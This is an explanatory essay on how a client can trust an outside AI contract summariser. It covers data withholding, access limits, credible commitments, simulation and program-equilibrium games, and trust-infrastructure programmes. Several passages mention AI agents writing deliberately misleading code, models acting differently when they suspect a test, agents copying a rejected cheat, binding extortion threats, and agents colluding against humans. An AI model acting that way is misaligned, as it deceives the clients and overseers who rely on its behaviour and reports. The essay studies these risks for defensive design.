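When no more evidence is available, the client can reduce the damage that misconduct would do. Suppose the summariser leaks one contract in 1,000 and each leak costs the client 100,000. The average loss is 100 per contract, more than the 75 that a good provider's work is worth. If the client removes the names and commercial details, a leak might cost only 5,000, which lowers the average loss to 5 per contract. To get the same reduction through testing, the client would have to find a provider that leaks at most one contract in 20,000, and showing that would take about 60,000 tests without a leak.

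The client could send only the indemnification clauses and the definitions they depend on, with the companies labelled "Party A" and "Party B" and each amount replaced by a placeholder. Its own software could restore the details when the summary comes back. The client should check that the summaries stay accurate, since the summariser may need some of the removed context. Some contracts will be identifiable even without names, and the client may decide not to send those.

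A firm that runs the summariser itself can also limit what the system can reach. To summarise a clause, the system doesn't need email, web access, permission to change files or a connection to other clients' stored contracts. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) states that an agent's potential for harm generally grows with its access and with the stakes. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the July incident, the institute tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, so that its safety depended less on how the models behaved. When several agents share a workspace, Vaid's results also suggest removing a rejected cheat from the shared record, since other agents may copy it.

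An outside provider's system runs on the provider's computers, so the client can't cut off its internet access. The client can still control what material it sends to the system and what happens to the result. The planner can treat each summary as a draft, keep the original contract and require a person's approval before anyone signs or sends anything. This keeps mistakes and some kinds of sabotage reversible. A leak can't be undone, so for confidential material the client has to decide what to withhold before the job begins.

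## Relying on commitments that can be checked

A client that can't predict what a provider will do with a contract may still be able to verify a commitment that restricts what the provider can do with it. If the client can check that the software receiving the contract can send it only back to the client, it matters much less whether the model or its operator would leak it if given the chance.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda, uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why commitment matters. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, they each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. Better information wouldn't help, because they already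 know everything about the game. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

The condition is essential because a player that promised to cooperate no matter what would lose to a defector. Dafoe and colleagues point out that conditional commitments are usually harder to make, because they bind an agent to a more complex pattern of behaviour. One of their examples is a compact among US states in which each member promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise.

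A commitment can be "soft", changing what an agent gains from each option, or "hard", removing options. For example, a bond is a soft commitment that deters only leaks somebody would discover, whereas software with no route to the outside is a hard commitment that prevents even leaks nobody would have noticed.

The summariser's provider could make a hard commitment with existing methods. It would publish the program that takes in the contract, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes everything else. Remote attestation would let the client ensure that only this program can open the contract, even if the provider later swapped in a different program. The usual limits of attestation would still apply, and the commitment would cover only confidentiality.

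### Binding threats

An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls credible commitments "dual-use" because they build trust but also make extortion and brinkmanship easier.

The kind of proof that makes a promise trustworthy can also make extortion work. Suppose a provider has a readable copy of a contract and threatens to publish it unless the client pays 20,000. Publication would cost the client 100,000 and the provider 5,000 in legal trouble. The client can reasonably refuse, since the provider would only lose by carrying out the threat. But if the provider can prove that it has given the copy to a program that will publish it at midnight unless the money arrives, paying would cost the client 80,000 less than refusing.

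The client could protect itself by committing never to pay, as long as it commits first and the provider can check the commitment. If both sides commit at the same time, the contract is published and both lose.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that a binding commitment may leave no recourse when the stakes are high. For example, a program that pays automatically on delivery will pay even if the summary delivered is wrong. A client can reduce this risk by agreeing only to narrow commitments that expire, or by letting a named person cancel them. If a named person can cancel, the other side has to trust that person.

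### Paying to predict a provider

A provider that can't bind itself may still earn trust by being predictable. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, for instance by running a copy of an AI agent to see what it will do. The table applies the paper's trust game to the planner and the summariser's provider, and lists the planner's payoff first. "Defecting" means exploiting the planner's trust, for example by selling the contract.

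| Planner's choice | Provider cooperates | Provider defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 10, 10 | −50, 20 |
| Walk away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then trust only a cooperator | 9, 10 | −1, 0 |

Without simulation, the provider would defect whenever the planner trusted it, so the planner walks away and both get nothing. Simulating every time isn't stable either. The provider would then always cooperate, the planner would save the cost by trusting blindly, and the provider would start defecting again. In the equilibrium with trust, both sides therefore have to vary their behaviour:

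- **How often the provider defects.** Simulation costs the planner c and saves it a loss of L whenever the provider would have defected. The planner is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when the chance of defection is c/L, which is 1/50, or 2%.
- **How often the planner simulates.** Cooperating always earns the provider 10. Defecting earns it 20, but only when the planner trusts blindly. The provider is indifferent when the planner simulates with probability 1 − 10/20, or 50%.

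The provider earns 10 on average and the planner earns 8.8 (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50), so both do better than without simulation. This equilibrium exists only if the planner does at least as well as it would by walking away, which requires a gain from cooperation of at least cL/(L − c), or about 1.02 here. With a gain of 10, the condition holds for a simulation cost of up to about 8.3.

Walking away also remains an equilibrium. If the planner expects the provider to defect at least 90% of the time, a simulation would find a cooperator too rarely to be worth running. The provider then has no chance to earn trust, so it gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

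How often the planner simulates depends only on the provider's payoffs, not on the cost of simulation. If that cost rises from 1 to 5, the provider defects 10% of the time instead of 2%, but the planner still simulates half the time. If defecting earned the provider 40 instead of 20, the planner would have to simulate 75% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation benefits only the simulator in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and that it can hurt both players when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

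The result also assumes that the simulated agent doesn't know about the simulation or can't react to it. Many leading models now suspect when they are being tested, and if an agent cooperated only when it suspected a simulation, the simulation would be worthless. A simulation, like a test of the model, reveals nothing about how the operator behaves.

### Providers that act at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running a copy may show how likely an action is but not which action the model will take. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) found in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* that such randomness can remove the benefit of simulation.

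Suppose a simulation in the planner's game reveals the provider's exact chance of cooperating. A provider that always cooperates could lower that chance to 99%, and the planner would still trust it, because trusting it would still be worth 9.4 on average. It could keep going down to 83.3%, where trusting it is worth nothing (0.833 × 10 − 0.167 × 50). A planner that had already paid for the simulation would still have no reason to walk away, but it couldn't recover what it paid. It therefore wouldn't pay for a simulation in the first place, and without one it walks away, as in the original game.

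Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the simulated agent sees the other side's move before acting. It can still help if the relying party can trust partially and the agent can't tell how much it is trusted. In their example, an investor who trusts fully gains 20 if the agent cooperates and loses 100 if it defects. An investor who trusts partially gains 10 or loses 25. If the agent's chance of cooperating falls below about 88%, the investor switches to partial trust. That is worse for the agent, so it has a reason to stay at 88%. Full trust is then worth about 5.9 to the investor, enough to cover a simulation cost of 2. At that cost, the agent's owner still sends an agent that always defects about 8% of the time, but both sides profit on average.

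The planner could extend partial trust by having a lawyer quietly check the summary before anyone relies on it. Removing names from the contract wouldn't have the same effect, because the provider would notice.

Simulation can still help when the two sides need to coordinate as well as trust each other, or when the simulated agent needs some privacy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent gains no advantage from learning that an agent plays each move a third of the time, but learning the agent's next move would let it win. Where privacy isn't a concern, the provider could commit to its random numbers in advance and let the planner's copy use them. The simulation would then predict the exact action, as in the 2023 model.

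### Agents that read each other's code

If two agents can read each other's code, they can make conditional commitments without an outside enforcer. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the two programs are identical and defects otherwise, each player gets a payoff of 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

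Tennenholtz also proves a much more general result. Programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, so an outcome where one player averages 1.5 and the other 4 is also an equilibrium. Transparent agents can therefore get stuck with an unequal deal, and the theorem doesn't determine which deal they will reach.

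Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since one extra blank line would make two otherwise cooperative programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that look for a proof that the other side will cooperate. These programs can cooperate with programs written differently, and a defector can't exploit them.

A simpler program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated copies cooperates unconditionally, which takes 20 levels on average. Every level above then copies that cooperation. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 only 5% of the time and averages 1.2, much less than the 3 it could get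 by cooperating. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs of this kind can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

Neural networks are a poor fit for these methods. Two companies' models will never be identical, and reading billions of weights doesn't reveal what a model will do. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. An agent would also have to prove that the code it showed was the code making its decisions. Most commercial providers also wouldn't want to show their weights to a competitor.

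### Experiments with language models

A language model can get around some of these problems by writing a short program to act for it. The other side then has to understand only the program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" to read such programs. This is more practical than requiring a proof, but the model's judgement may be wrong.

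*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested that judgement by giving models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they also scrambled the other names. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is too high to trust a stranger's code with a confidential contract.

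In a second experiment, agents built on the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in ten matches of ten rounds each. Between matches, each agent could read the program its opponent had just used and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents often wrote code designed to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later, as the agents began to react to past behaviour instead.

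Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to model which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations that started out mostly cooperative or mostly deceptive stayed that way. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the purely self-interested type took over. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation. Each match had ten rounds, which let players reward and punish each other, so the experiment doesn't test Tennenholtz's result for a single round.

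The most useful lesson for the contract summariser is to put the commitment in ordinary code. A short program can control where the contract goes, while the neural network only writes the summary. The planner's side then has to check only the program, not the network's weights. That check shouldn't rely on the program's comments or names, since a dishonest provider could write those to mislead the reader.

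### When silence is informative

If a provider can prove how accurate its system is but chooses not to, clients can learn from its silence. Suppose four equally common kinds of summariser are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and each provider can prove its figure at no cost. If clients assumed that a silent provider's summariser had average accuracy (75%), providers of the 90% and 80% kinds would publish their proof. The remaining two kinds would average 65%, so providers of the 70% kind would publish too. Only providers of the 60% kind would gain nothing by publishing, so clients could infer that a silent provider's summariser is right about 60% of the time.

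Economists call this process unravelling, and DiGiovanni and Clifton trace it to work from 1981. The opposite happens in a market where providers can't prove their claims, and the best providers leave first.

Unravelling can stop early if some honest providers have no proof to offer. Suppose half the providers of each kind have never taken a test. A provider whose test shows 70% can stay silent and pass as untested, because clients would value a silent provider at about 72%. Clients can make silence more informative by making tests cheap and widely available, so that fewer providers have a good excuse for it. Disclosure can also fail when it is costly.

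A provider may also show only its best results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more and choose which results to reveal. If the sender could gain by selecting results, and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender can't do as well as it could if limited to the announced test. An honest provider therefore has its own reason to want a public log of every test.

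### Disclosing only to a bound counterpart

Sometimes a provider can't prove one fact without revealing another that would hurt it. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries in a dispute over territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army, so it may offer too little and start a war that harms both. The second could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. A strong country may therefore stay silent, and war follows even though the country could have proved its strength.

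The second country can solve this by using a commitment device, which could be a program, that reveals the information only if the first country's device binds that country to accept a fair split and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, agents can reach any efficient outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect if the others punished it.

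Similarly, the provider of a summariser might let a client's agent inspect the whole system, including its private prompts, only if the agent can't copy the prompts or use them for anything except deciding whether to hire the provider.

Each side might wait for the other to disclose first. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt a program that occasionally cooperates whatever the other side does, though this gives an agent that cheats a small chance of benefiting. They also suggest a secure box where copies of the agents can read each other's full code. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

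In 2023, they wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to make commitments that this requires. Protected hardware can now provide part of the box, but it doesn't make the commitments inside a neural network readable.

### What is being built

*Scaling Trust*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a programme of nearly £50 million that funds tools and research for secure dealings between agents. It includes a planned test site called the Arena, where AI agents will run organisations in a small physical economy. The agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, and other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027, so there are no results from it yet.

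ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), lists credible commitments and access to other agents' code among the abilities that could give AI agents an advantage over people in making agreements. The February 2026 version dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core research area and added work on agents that design their own security protocols. The Arena will score agents both on completing their tasks and on following security policies, such as not leaking data.

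One of the thesis's goals is "verifiable forgetting", or proof that a recipient has deleted data or kept only what an agreement allows. A client needs this proof from a summariser that promises to keep no copy. However, a provider that has ever held a readable contract could have copied it, and proof that it deleted one copy does not rule out another, so any restriction on copying has to be in place before the contract arrives.

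The thesis also acknowledges that agents with cryptographic tools might collude against humans, but preventing this isn't the programme's main purpose. ARIA tells applicants in its *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* that the programme is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

One grant of £2.4 million supports the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch on 9 November 2026. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its company meets the specification, has low emissions and is financially stable, but the records that would prove this are confidential. CCTI wants to tie such records to their sources and let the supplier prove statements about the records without revealing them. A supplier could then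 prove its strengths without exposing its weaknesses, so clients would again have reason to be suspicious of suppliers that offer no proof.

CCTI hypothesizes that such proofs will let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't. The link to the physical world will be especially hard to secure. A proof can show that an emissions figure came from a particular meter and that nobody altered it afterwards, but someone still has to check that the meter is attached to the right chimney.
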